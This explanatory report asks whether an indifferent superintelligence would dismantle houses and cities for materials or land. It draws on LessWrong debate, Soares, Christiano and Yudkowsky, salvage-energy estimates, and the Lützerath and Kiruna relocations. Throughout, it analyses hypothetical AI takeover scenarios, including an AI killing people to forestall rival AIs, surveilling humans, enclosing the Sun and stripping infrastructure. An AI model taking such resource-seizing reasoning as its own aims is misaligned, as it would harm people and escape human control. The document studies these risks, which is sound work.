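# Would a superintelligence take human buildings apart for their materials?

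## What is claimed, and what would count as an answer

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. For about twenty years, people who study the risks of AI have argued over what one would do with the Earth, including its houses, roads and cities, if it could act without anyone's consent and were indifferent to humans. One view is that it would leave buildings standing, because it could find all the material it needs elsewhere and would lose nothing by ignoring them. Another is that it would take them apart anyway, because doing so would bring at least a tiny gain, and an agent that does not care about people has no reason to pass that up.

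Both views appeared in a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published a book about superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One reader thought the book supported a milder conclusion, that machines would push people to the margins. The reader doubted that machines would wreck people's homes because they had a better use for the bricks, arguing that leaving things alone takes less energy unless they are the main obstacle. The reader also doubted that a mind far beyond the human level would live on the same resources as people do.

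One commenter listed ways people could die without being targeted. Machines might take the richest energy sources, such as the oil fields, and collapse the modern economy. They might also let the oxygen level fall, since they do not breathe, or enclose the Sun. Another commenter disputed the point about effort, arguing that technical progress increases the number of profitable uses for any piece of matter. This shifts the balance from leaving things alone to remaking them, especially in a machine economy that grows by a third or more every year. The original reader was not persuaded, replying that better technology might equally help an agent pick out what deserves its attention, and asking why a wiser being would touch every atom in the universe.

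Nobody in the exchange worked out how much material a house would yield or what resources it would take to dismantle one. Without rough estimates of both, the disagreement mostly reflects differences in temperament.

### Where the two views come from

The destructive view goes back at least to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. He speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers to search for a proof more efficiently. The AI in this story isn't hostile to people, but its goal doesn't mention them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats the story from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook.

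Yudkowsky (2008) gave the view its slogan when he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The line comes from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. A Korean translation of the chapter dates the draft to 31 August 2006, so the wording may be two years older than the book.

People tend to quote the sentence alone, which leaves out a strong technical premise. In the chapter, it follows a passage on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that could build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such machinery could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and that people would survive only if the AI took account of existing patterns, such as living bodies, when it chose the new arrangement. If moving atoms from a wall to somewhere useful takes almost no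 effort, an indifferent AI has little reason to leave buildings standing. If it has to use excavators and furnaces, taking buildings apart may not be worthwhile, and the slogan doesn't address that case.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the physicist Frank Tipler for the opposite view. He claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. As they report it, his claim doesn't require the machine to care about people. It differs in this from other hopeful arguments they mention, such as Mark Waser's argument that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade benefit them.

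Tipler's argument also differs from the one about effort in the 2025 exchange, although the two often appear together. Tipler argues that there are plenty of resources elsewhere, while the LessWrong reader argues that taking things is more trouble than leaving them. Soares responds to the argument from plenty in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He says an AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun's energy and the much smaller amount in Earth's living things, and will harvest both if the living things hold more energy than it takes to get at them.

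It seems right that a large supply of material elsewhere doesn't make a small supply nearby worthless. But that doesn't refute the argument from effort. Soares's own test takes effort into account, and the LessWrong reader's point was that people underestimate it.

### The terms

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers machines that can outperform the best human brains in practically every field. The definition describes how capable such a machine is, but doesn't specify its purpose.

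An *indifferent agent* has goals that give no value, positive or negative, to the state of people or their buildings. A city, a forest and a crater on the same spot have equal value under those goals. An AI with even a very slight preference for preserving or destroying cities is not indifferent in this sense.

Such an agent may still do a lot with buildings because of its *instrumental goals*, which are things it seeks because they help with other goals. Energy, matter and computing power are the usual examples. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable systems of almost any design would have reasons to collect resources and keep themselves running, whatever their final goals. So an agent that doesn't care about houses can still have a use for the copper in them.

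How useful something is to the agent depends on the *marginal gain*, which is what the agent gets by taking one more thing, given everything it already has. Soares roughly estimates that burning the plants and animals on a square metre gives about ten times the energy that could be collected from a square metre of sunlight in a day, though he is quoting the figure from memory and has not done the calculation for years. If he is right, a machine that could collect the sunlight there for the next million years would gain only ten extra days' worth of energy, once, by burning what grows there. Soares thinks this small early boost would matter because it could speed up the machine's thinking or its space probes, and some distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach if the probes leave late.

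*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best use that an agent gives up when it leaves something as it is. Leaving a house alone can have an opportunity cost even if it "costs nothing" in the sense people usually mean, which is that it takes no robots or fuel. If a power plant would fit on the plot, the agent goes without the plant's output every year the house stands.

Taking a building apart uses time that a robot could spend digging ore, so the abundance Tipler describes still matters. While robots are few and good ore is plentiful, the ore a robot could dig in a day may well be worth more than the cable it could strip from an office block. Plenty elsewhere can therefore protect a building, but only as long as machines or time are short. Once the agent has more robots than it needs for better jobs, the building loses this protection, however much ore is left.

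A building may also be useful to the agent intact. One participant in the 2025 exchange found it hard to imagine that an early superintelligence would not want the electricity that existing human plants produce. An agent that wanted this electricity would have a selfish reason to keep the power stations and the grid in good repair, at least until it could build better ones. An indifferent agent therefore dismantles a building for its materials when their value in their next use (salvage value) is greater than the value of the resources needed to take them plus the value of the structure in working order (value in use).

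### Four ways to lose a building

The LessWrong reader asked about taking buildings apart for their bricks, but most of the replies were about other ways buildings could be lost. An agent can destroy a building because it wants the materials or the land underneath. Nearby industry can also ruin the building as a by-product, or the agent can take the sunlight and leave the building useless.

A building counts as taken apart for its materials only if getting those materials is the purpose of dismantling it. Whether that happens depends on how valuable the salvaged materials are, how much work it takes to recover them, and whether the same elements are easier to get elsewhere.

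An agent that wants the site will remove a building even if its materials are worthless, and the rubble might never be used. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He notes that the economic theory of trade does not imply that Europeans would have got richer by trading peacefully with the Native Americans and leaving them their land, since the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. Likewise, showing that nobody would want a house's bricks does not show that nobody would want its plot.

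A superintelligence could damage buildings as a by-product of industry, without wanting the buildings or the land they stand on. Factories give off heat and fumes, and enough of them would change the air and the climate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought rapid industrial growth wrecking the Earth's climate was more important than the enclosure of the Sun and much more plausible. In this case, the agent would be choosing how fast and how carefully to build, and it might never consider any particular town.

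The Earth would lose its sunlight and freeze if the agent surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of orbiting collectors that together capture much or all of its light. Soares points out that an AI need not consume people's bodies to kill them, because consuming the Sun works just as well. The buildings might last longest in this case, so a prediction that they would be left standing could be correct even though everyone inside had died.

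That last possibility shows why it matters to keep the four losses separate, which people in the debate rarely do. The commenter who listed ways to die in 2025 went from oil fields to oxygen to the Sun within a few sentences. Soares begins with atoms, moves on to the energy in plants and animals, and then turns to the Sun. Each of these may be a good reason to worry, but proof that the Sun is worth collecting is no evidence that a house is worth dismantling. On the other side, the LessWrong reader went from thinking that bricks are not worth the trouble to doubting that machines would cause everyone's death. That does not follow, because three of the four losses don't depend on what bricks are worth.

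### Destruction in a fight for control

Soares argues that a superintelligence would have a further reason, unrelated to resources, to destroy people and what they have built. Humanity has just produced one superintelligence and might produce another, which could be a real rival. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever they build next, or to monitor everyone closely enough to catch each attempt despite their efforts to evade it. By this reasoning, an AI might destroy a chip factory or a data centre without using any of the materials.

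Christiano accepts the reason for weak AIs and mostly rejects it for strong ones. An AI in the middle of a takeover might make threats and carry them out, or might have no reliable way to neutralise people short of killing them. He considers the problem negligible for a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humans to far below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. These are guesses, and nobody in the thread shows a calculation. Still, an AI that could dismantle the Earth's cities at leisure could probably also monitor the people in them.

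Christiano points out that growing a few days faster barely changes what a whole society ends up with, but can give one contender in a war between AIs a much larger share. He thought such a war was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, ranking it above being killed by an AI that doesn't care about people and wants the resources. War could also make it worthwhile to collect scrap steel that no one would bother with in peacetime. The question about buildings is therefore clearest when one agent has already won, or several have settled their differences, and no one is rushing to beat an enemy.

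### What an answer would have to show

This report assumes an AI with the power to do as it likes with the Earth. How likely such an AI is and how soon it might come are separate questions, so someone can be sure that a superintelligence would take every city apart for materials and also think that nobody will ever build one.

The LessWrong reader thought superhuman intelligence was unpredictable by definition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that you cannot predict the next move of a much stronger chess program, but you can predict with great confidence that it will win. In the same way, they argue, one can expect a highly capable agent to gather resources without knowing how it will do so. The comparison helps less than they suggest, because the rules of chess define winning and nobody knows what the agent's goal would be. The claim about instrumental goals, that energy and matter are useful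 for nearly anything, does carry over. But predicting whether a particular terraced street would be a sensible place to get them is more like predicting a single move.

The question has to be argued case by case. A convincing yes would specify the kind of loss and the type and number of the agent's tools, and show that an indifferent agent would be better off going through with it. Soares concedes that the gain is small and is not troubled by it, so a convincing no would have to show that the agent would lose more than it gained, counting the other work its machines could have been doing. The only other way to reach a no in the formal model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares built to test claims like Tipler's is to drop the assumption that the agent is indifferent. Soares also allows that an AI would not kill people if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever it could make out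 of their parts.

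## Taking houses and cities apart for their materials

A building is worth dismantling if S − C > U, where S is the salvage value of its materials, C is the full cost of removing and reworking them, including machine time, and U is the building's value in use.

It is easy to set S too high by valuing a house's copper at what the motors made from it would be worth. An agent that could get the same copper from a mine gains only the resources it saves by taking the copper from the house instead. If a kilogram takes 50 megajoules (MJ) of energy to get from a mine and 10 MJ to get from a wall, using the wall's copper saves 40 MJ, enough to run a small electric heater for about ten hours. The copper in the wall is worth as much as the motor only if the agent is already taking all it can from the mines and still has uses for more.

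Much of the disagreement about abundance comes from confusing which source of a material an agent would use first with when it would stop collecting. Suppose an agent would spend up to 100 MJ to get a kilogram of copper, and that a kilogram takes 10 MJ to get from scrap, 50 MJ from ore and many thousands from seawater. The agent would start with scrap because that takes the least energy, but when it stops depends on how much copper it can use. If it wants only a few tonnes, scrap is enough and it never opens a mine. If it can always use another kilogram, it takes the scrap and then the ore, but leaves the copper in seawater because extracting it would take more than 100 MJ a kilogram.

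An agent may mine asteroids before cities because asteroids hold far more iron, but it will still take cities apart eventually if their iron is worth the effort of extracting and the agent still has uses for more iron by then. Soares relies on this reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* when he says an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere.

If the agent doesn't use a house, it gives up S − C by leaving the materials where they are. One ordinary house is enough for a rough estimate of this amount.

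### A house in Michigan

*Life-Cycle Energy, Costs, and Strategies for Improving a Single-Family House* (Keoleian, Blanchard and Reppe, 2001) lists everything that went into a new two-storey home in Ann Arbor, down to the carpet and light bulbs. The house had 228 square metres of living space, a basement and a two-car garage. Its materials weighed 306 tonnes, including about 13 tonnes for fifty years of repairs and replacements. Concrete and gravel, mostly in the foundation and basement, made up almost 80% of the weight.

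They also worked out how much energy it takes to make a kilogram of each material from scratch, counting the fuel burned in mines, mills and power stations. They left out recycling, but the energy needed to melt a metal gives a lower limit for recycling it. Heating copper from room temperature and melting it takes about 0.7 MJ per kilogram, compared with about 1.3 for steel and 1.1 for aluminium. Real plants need several times more, because furnaces leak heat, power stations waste fuel and the scrap needs sorting. The last column below uses ten times the minimum, which is probably too high for clean scrap.

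| Material | Amount in the house (kg) | Energy to make from raw material (MJ/kg) | Energy gained by salvage (GJ, thousands of MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 181,000 | 1.6 | close to none |
| Gravel | 62,800 | 0.9 | close to none |
| Lumber | 15,300 | 28.5, including 17.7 held in the wood | about 270, if burned |
| Steel | 3,900 | 28.8 | about 62 |
| Facing brick | 475 | 4.5 | 2 at most |
| Copper | 257 | 48.7 | about 11 |

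The first three columns come from Keoleian and colleagues, and the last is a rough calculation from those three. The steel figure is somewhat higher than the amount in the house at any one time, because it includes refrigerators and washing machines that the owners would have replaced over the years. Aluminium is by far the best metal to salvage, since producing a kilogram takes 208 MJ from ore and perhaps 11 MJ from scrap, but the house contains too little of it to appear in the list of its thirty main materials.

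The surprise is the timber. As a source of energy, the house is worth several times more as firewood than as scrap metal.

Chemistry explains most of the pattern. Iron ore is essentially rust, and smelting removes the oxygen. However good the technology, this step takes at least 7 MJ per kilogram for iron and 31 MJ per kilogram for aluminium, so using a steel beam instead of ore will always save that energy. Timber offers a similar saving because trees used sunlight to separate carbon from oxygen. Brick and concrete offer almost no saving because they consist mostly of silicon, calcium and aluminium bound to oxygen, much like the rock under the house. A superintelligence that wanted those elements would gain almost nothing by taking them from a wall.

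Crushed concrete can replace gravel, but this would save little energy. New gravel takes only 0.9 MJ per kilogram, and much of that goes to crushing and hauling, which old concrete also needs. Reusing an intact brick saves the energy of firing a new one, if the agent builds with brick and is willing to chip off the old mortar.

The energy needed to take the house apart is harder to estimate. Keoleian and colleagues call it relatively insignificant beside the 16,000 GJ the house uses over fifty years, and they assume the concrete foundation stays in the ground. If an excavator worked on the house for forty hours and burned 20 litres of diesel an hour, it would use about 30 GJ. The metals alone save about 73 GJ, some 40 GJ more than the excavator uses, and the timber adds a good deal more. If the house has no value in use to the agent, it passes the test on energy, though the gain is no bigger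 than a modest household's fuel use.

The house does much worse on machine time. An ordinary excavator can load something like 100 tonnes of rock an hour, or 4,000 tonnes in the same week. At a typical copper grade of about 0.6%, that much ore holds 24 tonnes of copper, roughly ninety times what is in the house. The house is less than 0.1% copper by weight, a lower grade than the ore, but its copper is already metal and comes in long pieces. The mine also needs mills and smelters, so counting only excavator time overstates the mine's advantage. Even so, an agent with energy to spare and few machines would use them at the mine, while one with plenty of machines and little energy would use some of them to take houses apart.

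An agent could get energy from a house much more easily by cutting off its gas and electricity. Running the house took 91% of those 16,000 GJ, or about 290 GJ a year. In three months, the agent would gain as much energy as it could save by recovering all the metal. It wouldn't have to demolish the house, but the people living there would lose their heating.

### Brick terraces and steel sheds

The LessWrong reader asked about bricks, and the Michigan house has less than half a tonne of them. British houses have far more masonry. *Mapping material use and modelling the embodied carbon in UK construction* (Drewniok, Cruz Azevedo and colleagues, 2022) models the country's common building types and estimates that a typical home contains about 1.2 tonnes of hardcore (concrete, blocks, bricks and similar rubble) per square metre of floor. Its model semi-detached house has 94 square metres of floor,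 so it contains about 113 tonnes of hardcore. Around a third of that is concrete in the foundation trenches.

At sixty bricks per square metre, a semi-detached house with 90 square metres of brick-faced wall would have 5,400 bricks, weighing about 15 tonnes. Firing that many bricks takes about 65 GJ, nearly as much energy as recovering the Michigan house's metals saves. But reusing the bricks would save that energy only for an agent that needs bricks, and it's hard to see what a machine economy would build out of second-hand ones.

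Rubble is worth so little that British builders use it when a house comes down but don't demolish houses to get it. According to Drewniok and colleagues, the UK recovers about 92% of its construction and demolition waste, and hardcore makes up 80% of the material from demolition. Yet the country demolished only about 9,500 homes in 2018. An agent might behave the same way. If it cleared a street for some other reason, it could well use the rubble, because it would already have spent most of C.

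Industrial buildings are better targets. One of the models is a single-storey unit with 5,000 square metres of floor and 250 tonnes of structural steel. Recovering that steel would save about 4,000 GJ on the assumptions used above. If the roof and wall cladding were aluminium instead of steel, the cladding would weigh about 34 tonnes, and recovering it would save a further 6,700 GJ. Per square metre of floor, the metal in this building is worth about seven times as much as the metal in the Michigan house. An agent looking for scrap would therefore strip the warehouses on the edge of town long before the terraced houses in the centre.

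### What thieves and shipbreakers do

Thieves already cut copper pipe and cable out of empty houses, street lights and railway lines to sell the metal, and the damage usually costs far more to repair than the metal sells for.

At $10 a kilogram, the copper in the Michigan house would sell for about $2,600. Keoleian and colleagues put the market value of the new house and its land at $240,000, so a thief who took all the copper would get about 1% of that and leave behind opened walls, dead circuits and perhaps a flooded basement.

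The thief can still be rational. He weighs the scrap price against a night's work and the chance of getting caught, and he ignores the house's value to its owner because he will never live there. An indifferent agent would treat any building it doesn't use the same way. A home may be worth a hundred times its copper, but that doesn't protect it, because the owner's loss isn't part of U.

The thief may have nothing more profitable to do that night, while a superintelligence could have its machines mining or building other machines, so it would give up more by using them to strip walls. That is some reason to hope it would leave buildings alone. But the thief takes only the copper he can carry before morning, and a superintelligence that had already won would have no such deadline.

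Theft also shows that a building can lose its useful materials and stay standing, since thieves leave the bricks. A careful agent with cheap machines might similarly take the wiring, boilers and roof timbers from a brick terrace and leave the walls. That would be little better than demolition for people who need somewhere to live.

An old ship is the best example of a structure that owners take apart completely. It is mostly steel and can sail to the breaker's yard. Its owner receives both the ship's earnings and the scrap price, so he sells it for scrap when that pays better than keeping it in service. Houses, by contrast, don't move, and the Michigan house is about 1.3% steel.

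### Everything people have built

A single house yields a modest gain, but there are many houses. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that the solid objects people have made and still use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, most of it concrete and loose stone. The total was growing by about 30 billion tonnes a year and had been doubling roughly every twenty years.

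*Weighing the global built environment* (Haberl, Baumgart and colleagues, 2024) estimates that buildings alone contained 547 billion tonnes of material in 2019, with a range of 391 to 672 billion. The estimate combines satellite measurements of building volume with typical amounts of material per cubic metre, and attributes about 60% of the total to single-family houses. Minerals such as concrete and brick account for 89% of the total and metals for 5.4%, or about 29 billion tonnes.

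Their map covers the world in squares 90 metres across, and they suggest using it to look for recyclable materials. A superintelligence could use the same map, so it would have little need to do its own survey first.

These estimates could be well off. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (2025), a review of 32 studies, found considerable uncertainty in this kind of accounting. But an error of a factor of two would hardly matter here, because everything people have made is about two ten-billionths of the Earth's mass and about four ten-trillionths of the combined mass of the planets.

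Human bodies are an even smaller share of the planets' mass. If 7.5 billion people weigh 70 kilograms each, they make up about two parts in 10,000 trillion. Housing them in space habitats that weigh a thousand times as much as they do would raise the share to about two parts in 10 trillion. Those habitats would weigh about half as much as everything people have built on Earth.

If the agent needed a billion seconds, or about thirty years, to turn all the planets into spacecraft at a steady rate, sparing the material for that habitat would delay it by 0.2 milliseconds. This calculation assumes that the agent never takes matter from outside the solar system, has machinery that can rearrange any atoms, wants only atoms, and values each additional tonne as much as the last. Its weakest assumption is that every tonne is equally easy to reach, because copper in a city is far easier to get at than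 copper in the Earth's core, let alone anything inside Jupiter.

Christiano guessed in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The mass of everything people have built falls a little below the bottom of that range.

These fractions are tiny because they compare cities with planets, which nobody can mine yet. Cities hold a lot of material compared with what industry produces today. The metal in the world's buildings weighs about as much as fifteen years of steel production at the present rate, which is just under two billion tonnes a year. If recovering it saved 16 MJ per kilogram, as in the Michigan calculation for steel, the total saving would equal about nine months of humanity's present energy use. Burning the wood in all the buildings would supply about another seven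 months.

So an agent that tore down every building on Earth would gain enough energy to meet human demand for roughly sixteen months at today's rate of use, before subtracting the energy used in demolition. If demolition took as much energy per tonne as it does in Michigan, the total would fall by about a month. This is a large gain for an agent whose power supply is still about the size of humanity's. An agent collecting a noticeable fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could gather the same amount in an afternoon, because the ground receives several thousand times as much power as people now use.

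Humanity's machines already move earth and rock fast enough to shift the weight of all the world's buildings in less than two years. *Delineating the Technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of about 320 billion tonnes a year. Taking apart wiring and roof trusses is slower than digging, but the amount of material alone wouldn't stop a machine economy larger than ours.

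#### Materials for use in space

An agent building in space would have little reason to take most of what people have made. Lifting a kilogram from the ground out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 MJ (surface gravity multiplied by the Earth's radius), and rockets use many times more because they also have to lift their fuel. Even the minimum is more than twice the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel from ore, and about forty times that needed to make a kilogram of concrete. Only materials that take a lot of energy to produce, such as aluminium, could still save energy if sent up from Earth.

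Gravity on an asteroid a kilometre across is so weak that anything moving at a slow walking pace escapes. The agent then has to move the material to where it is wanted, and changing its speed by five kilometres a second takes about 12 MJ per kilogram, only a fifth of the minimum for leaving the Earth. The asteroid belt has about two million times the mass of everything humans have made, and some asteroids contain a lot of metallic iron.

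This is the best version of the argument from plenty, but it too is about the order in which an agent would take materials. It makes a good case that an agent expanding through the solar system would leave city rubble in place for a long time, but it doesn't show that 63 MJ would always be too much energy to use to lift a kilogram. About four days of average sunlight on one square metre of ground supplies that much. If the agent came to think a kilogram of ordinary matter was worth that energy, it would have reason to lift the bedrock too, and it would take the buildings along with the rest of the planet.

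### Living things as fuel

Soares's figure, given from memory, for the energy in plants and animals is about ten days of sunlight on the same ground, which is fairly close. Elhacham and colleagues put the dry weight of all living things at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, nearly all of it plants. Spread over the land, where most of it grows, that is about 7.4 kilograms per square metre. Dry wood holds 17.7 MJ per kilogram, according to Keoleian and colleagues, so the average square metre of land holds about 130 MJ of fuel. The ground receives roughly 16 MJ of sunlight per square metre on an average day, so the fuel equals about eight days of sunlight on land, or two and a half days if sunlight on the oceans is included.

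A dense tropical forest might have 30 kilograms of dry matter per square metre, which holds about as much energy as a month of sunlight on the same area. A timber house holds more per square metre than most forests. The Michigan house and its garage cover about 200 square metres and contain more than 75 kilograms of lumber per square metre, equivalent to nearly three months of sunlight. Forests still hold far more in total, since the wood in buildings weighs only about 2% as much as all living things.

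Wood also passes Soares's test of yielding more energy than it takes to obtain. Living matter is about half water, and boiling off a kilogram of water takes about 2.6 MJ, which leaves roughly 15 of the original 17.7 MJ. Even turning trees into kiln-dried lumber, which is much more involved than burning them, takes only 10.7 MJ per kilogram. An agent wouldn't need nanotechnology to get net energy from wood, since people have done it with axes for thousands of years.

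The gain matters more if the agent takes it early. The energy in all living things would meet humanity's present demand for about thirty years, so an agent with a few million robots and a shortage of power might be strongly tempted to use the forests. Once it had covered the world's deserts in solar panels, the forests would hold only as much energy as the panels produce in several months. Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, called the biosphere's energy a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable.

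Soares would expect the value of taking living things apart to rise. He argues in the same post that people haven't broken cows down for spare parts largely because they can't yet reassemble the parts into anything more useful than a cow. Better technology should increase S for buildings in the same way, up to a point. It can create new uses for carbon and copper, but it can also make copper from ore cheaper, which lowers the value of salvaged copper. The commenter who told the LessWrong reader that progress always creates more profitable uses for matter considered only the new uses.

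### While the agent still needs the grid

Salvage is most valuable early on, when energy is scarce and new metal is hard to produce. But this is also when an AI has the most reason to keep human infrastructure working, because the AI depends on it.

An early superintelligence would run on human-made chips in data centres powered by human power stations. Galbraith and colleagues describe the world's built objects as a system that supports its own growth, in which mining machines depend on transport, metal plants and factories that in turn produce more machines. They attribute growth of more than 3% a year since 1900 to this loop. An agent that melted down a machine tool for its steel would get a few tonnes of metal once and lose every machine the tool could have helped to make.

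By one estimate, transport infrastructure makes up about a third of the mass of everything people have built, and an early AI would want most of it intact. Vehicles, ships and machinery make up less than 2%, but they do most of the physical work, so the AI would start by dismantling them only if it were very short of scrap.

The agent has less reason to preserve houses. Robots don't need housing, so at first a house is useful to the agent only because someone who lives there keeps a power station running or services the machines in a chip factory. Those workers also need food, heating and hospitals, which take a large part of the human economy to supply, so the agent has a reason to preserve much more than the factories themselves. Once robots can do the maintenance, the agent still has a use for the power station but not for the town next to it.

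The agent would give up other human structures gradually. It would keep a power station as long as replacing its output took more resources than running it, after accounting for the value of the station's scrap. That might change within months if machines could build solar farms with few resources. Chip factories would probably last longer. They rely on extremely precise equipment and very pure materials from many suppliers, and the agent would be foolish to dismantle the factories or their suppliers before it had a replacement for each.

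An AI's incentive to preserve the electricity grid can reverse abruptly. While it depends on overhead power lines, it would guard them more carefully than people do. But the lines are largely high-grade aluminium, hung in the open on steel towers, which makes them close to ideal scrap. Once the AI generates power next to its own machines, it could strip the disconnected lines, even while the brick houses below are still not worth taking apart.

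## Clearing buildings for the land they stand on

The test for salvage, S − C > U, leaves out the value of the ground under a building. Let L be the extra value an agent gets from using the building's site instead of the best empty one. The agent clears the building if L + S − C > U. If it dumps the rubble, S is zero and C is only the cost of demolition.

L depends on what the agent wants to do with the land. A solar farm in a suburb produces no more than one in an equally sunny desert, so L is close to zero while unused desert remains. Coal can only be mined where it lies, so L can be enormous for land above a coal seam.

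People often clear homes to make way for dams, mines, roads and new districts. Michael Cernea, a sociologist who worked on resettlement at the World Bank, estimated in the 2000s that such projects displace about 15 million people a year, up from about 10 million in the 1990s. The figure is rough because nobody keeps a proper worldwide count. It comes to about one person in 500 each year, so the risk to any given house is low even though clearance is common worldwide.

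### Lützerath

Lützerath was a hamlet in western Germany at the edge of Garzweiler, an open-cast mine where the energy company RWE digs lignite, a wet, low-grade coal. According to *Germany* (Pieper, 2022), a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, RWE began tearing down the hamlet's farms and houses around 2006. Of about 90 residents, 14 were left at the end of 2020. The others took compensation, and most moved a few kilometres west.

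The reasons RWE (2023) gave for needing the site concerned its coal and earth, not its buildings. The coal would help Germany burn less gas during the energy crisis, and the company needed the earth to restore the worked-out parts of its mines.

The amount of coal the site added was disputed. *Fragen und Antworten zum Eckpunktepapier* (2022), a set of questions and answers from North Rhine-Westphalia's economy ministry on the state's deal with RWE, put the need at up to 280 million tonnes from the whole mine. It also mentioned a study by the CoalExit Research Group that found enough coal without touching Lützerath. The campaign group Attac reproduced a third estimate in *Der toxische Deal um Lützerath*, of 124 million tonnes for power stations and 55 million for refined coal products. The total was 179 million tonnes, and the coal under the village would be needed only above 170 million.

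On that third estimate, clearing the village gained RWE 9 million tonnes of coal. Garzweiler produces about 35 million tonnes a year, according to E&E News' *German villages in path of coal mine turn into ghost towns*, so RWE cleared Lützerath for about three months' output, or about three years' output on the ministry's upper figure.

Even three months' output held far more energy than recycling the buildings could have saved. At roughly 9 MJ per kilogram, 9 million tonnes of lignite hold about 80 million GJ. If the hamlet had fifty houses with as much metal as the one in Michigan, recycling all of it would have saved less than 4,000 GJ, or under one 20,000th as much. Digging and burning the coal wastes more than half its energy, but what remains is still thousands of times the saving from recycling.

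The last farmer, Eckardt Heukamp, refused to sell. German mining law lets a public authority transfer land to a mining company in return for compensation, and the regional government gave RWE early possession of his property. RWE announced in *OVG Münster bestätigt Rechtmäßigkeit der Besitzeinweisung in Lützerath* (2022) that a higher court had upheld this decision in March 2022. Heukamp later reached an agreement with the company and, according to the weekly Jungle World, gave up the farm that October.

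Climate activists had moved into the village by then. The county banned anyone from staying there, and the courts refused to suspend the ban. The clearance was under way by 13 January 2023, when *Versammlungsfreiheit in Lützerath* (Hohnerlein, 2023) discussed whether the ban respected the protesters' right of assembly.

The deal with RWE moved the end of lignite power in the region from 2038 to 2030. The ministry's *Fragen und Antworten zum Ergebnisbericht Braunkohleausstieg 2030* (2022) confirmed that this spared five neighbouring villages and three farms from the mine. Years of protest had probably helped give the Green ministers who negotiated the deal a reason to want an early exit. Voters could change how much coal RWE was allowed to dig, even though activists in treehouses couldn't stop the excavators.

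### Kiruna

Kiruna, in Arctic Sweden, grew up around an iron mine at the end of the 19th century. The ore slopes down beneath the town, and the state-owned company LKAB now works on a main level 1,365 metres below ground. Janonius Loewgren explains in *Twist and Tango*, a 2025 conference paper on the law behind the town's relocation, that removing the ore deforms the ground above and that the damage has spread towards the town centre. The municipality announced in 2004 that the town would have to move.

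The Kiruna mine is very valuable. LKAB, which owns it, produces 86% of the European Union's iron ore, and ChemXplore's *LKAB raises mineral resources by 900 million tonnes to 7.2 billion tonnes* puts Kiruna's reserves at 544 million tonnes at the end of 2025. The Christian Science Monitor's *Swedish town pays a price for its mining success* reports that LKAB's mines in Kiruna and nearby Gällivare made 21 billion Swedish kronor (about $2 billion) in profit in 2022, and that over a third of it went to the state.

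About 6,000 people have already moved, according to ArcticToday's *Kiruna the Swedish city on the move*. In August 2025 LKAB announced in *Continued mining affects more of Kiruna* that another 6,000 people and 2,700 homes would have to make way for the mine within ten years. The town had about 19,000 inhabitants when the process began, so the mine will eventually move well over half of them.

LKAB's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) says the company has paid about 37 billion kronor since 2006 for the changes in Kiruna and Gällivare and has set aside another 32 billion. A page on LKAB's website gives a lower figure for payments, 23.7 billion. In Kiruna the company has built about 1,800 replacement homes. It has moved about 30 buildings whole, including the wooden church, and demolished many others.

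Under terms LKAB (2025) published that September, owners in the newly affected area can choose either a new home or the market value plus 25% and the offer of a rented flat. The company expects this phase to cost 22.5 billion kronor, or about 8 million kronor ($850,000) per home, although this also covers other kinds of property. The cost per home is therefore about three hundred times what the copper in the Michigan house would sell for.

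The mining company can afford to clear the buildings. The cost of 22.5 billion kronor is about 41 kronor per tonne of ore in Kiruna's reserves, or about 4% of the 2025 iron ore price of about 1,000 kronor a tonne. The actual share is higher because some of the rock is waste, but it is probably still below 10%.

The Minerals Act makes LKAB pay for the damage its mining does. The Act can also force a sale, and Janonius Loewgren reports that only two owners opposed the compulsory step for a large part of the old centre in 2022. But the company can't mine under a residential district until the municipality rezones it, which gives the town council leverage over the mine. LKAB also needs workers, and its head of community development told High North News, in *Mining Company LKAB Supports Kiruna Municipality to Secure Relocation Process*, that mining requires a functioning community where people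 want to live. When the municipality ran out of money in 2026, LKAB agreed to a package worth 1.8 billion kronor.

Not everyone has been fully compensated. One resident told The Christian Science Monitor that she got less than she was promised for her flat and couldn't afford a new one. In LKAB's own survey, the share of people in Kiruna who trust the company fell by 19 percentage points in a year, to 55%.

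The law affects both which towns the company clears and what happens to the residents. LKAB says it would have to stop mining if the cost of moving people became too high. An owner that paid only for bulldozers could keep mining long after that point, so it would clear streets to reach much poorer ore.

### Hawking's anthill

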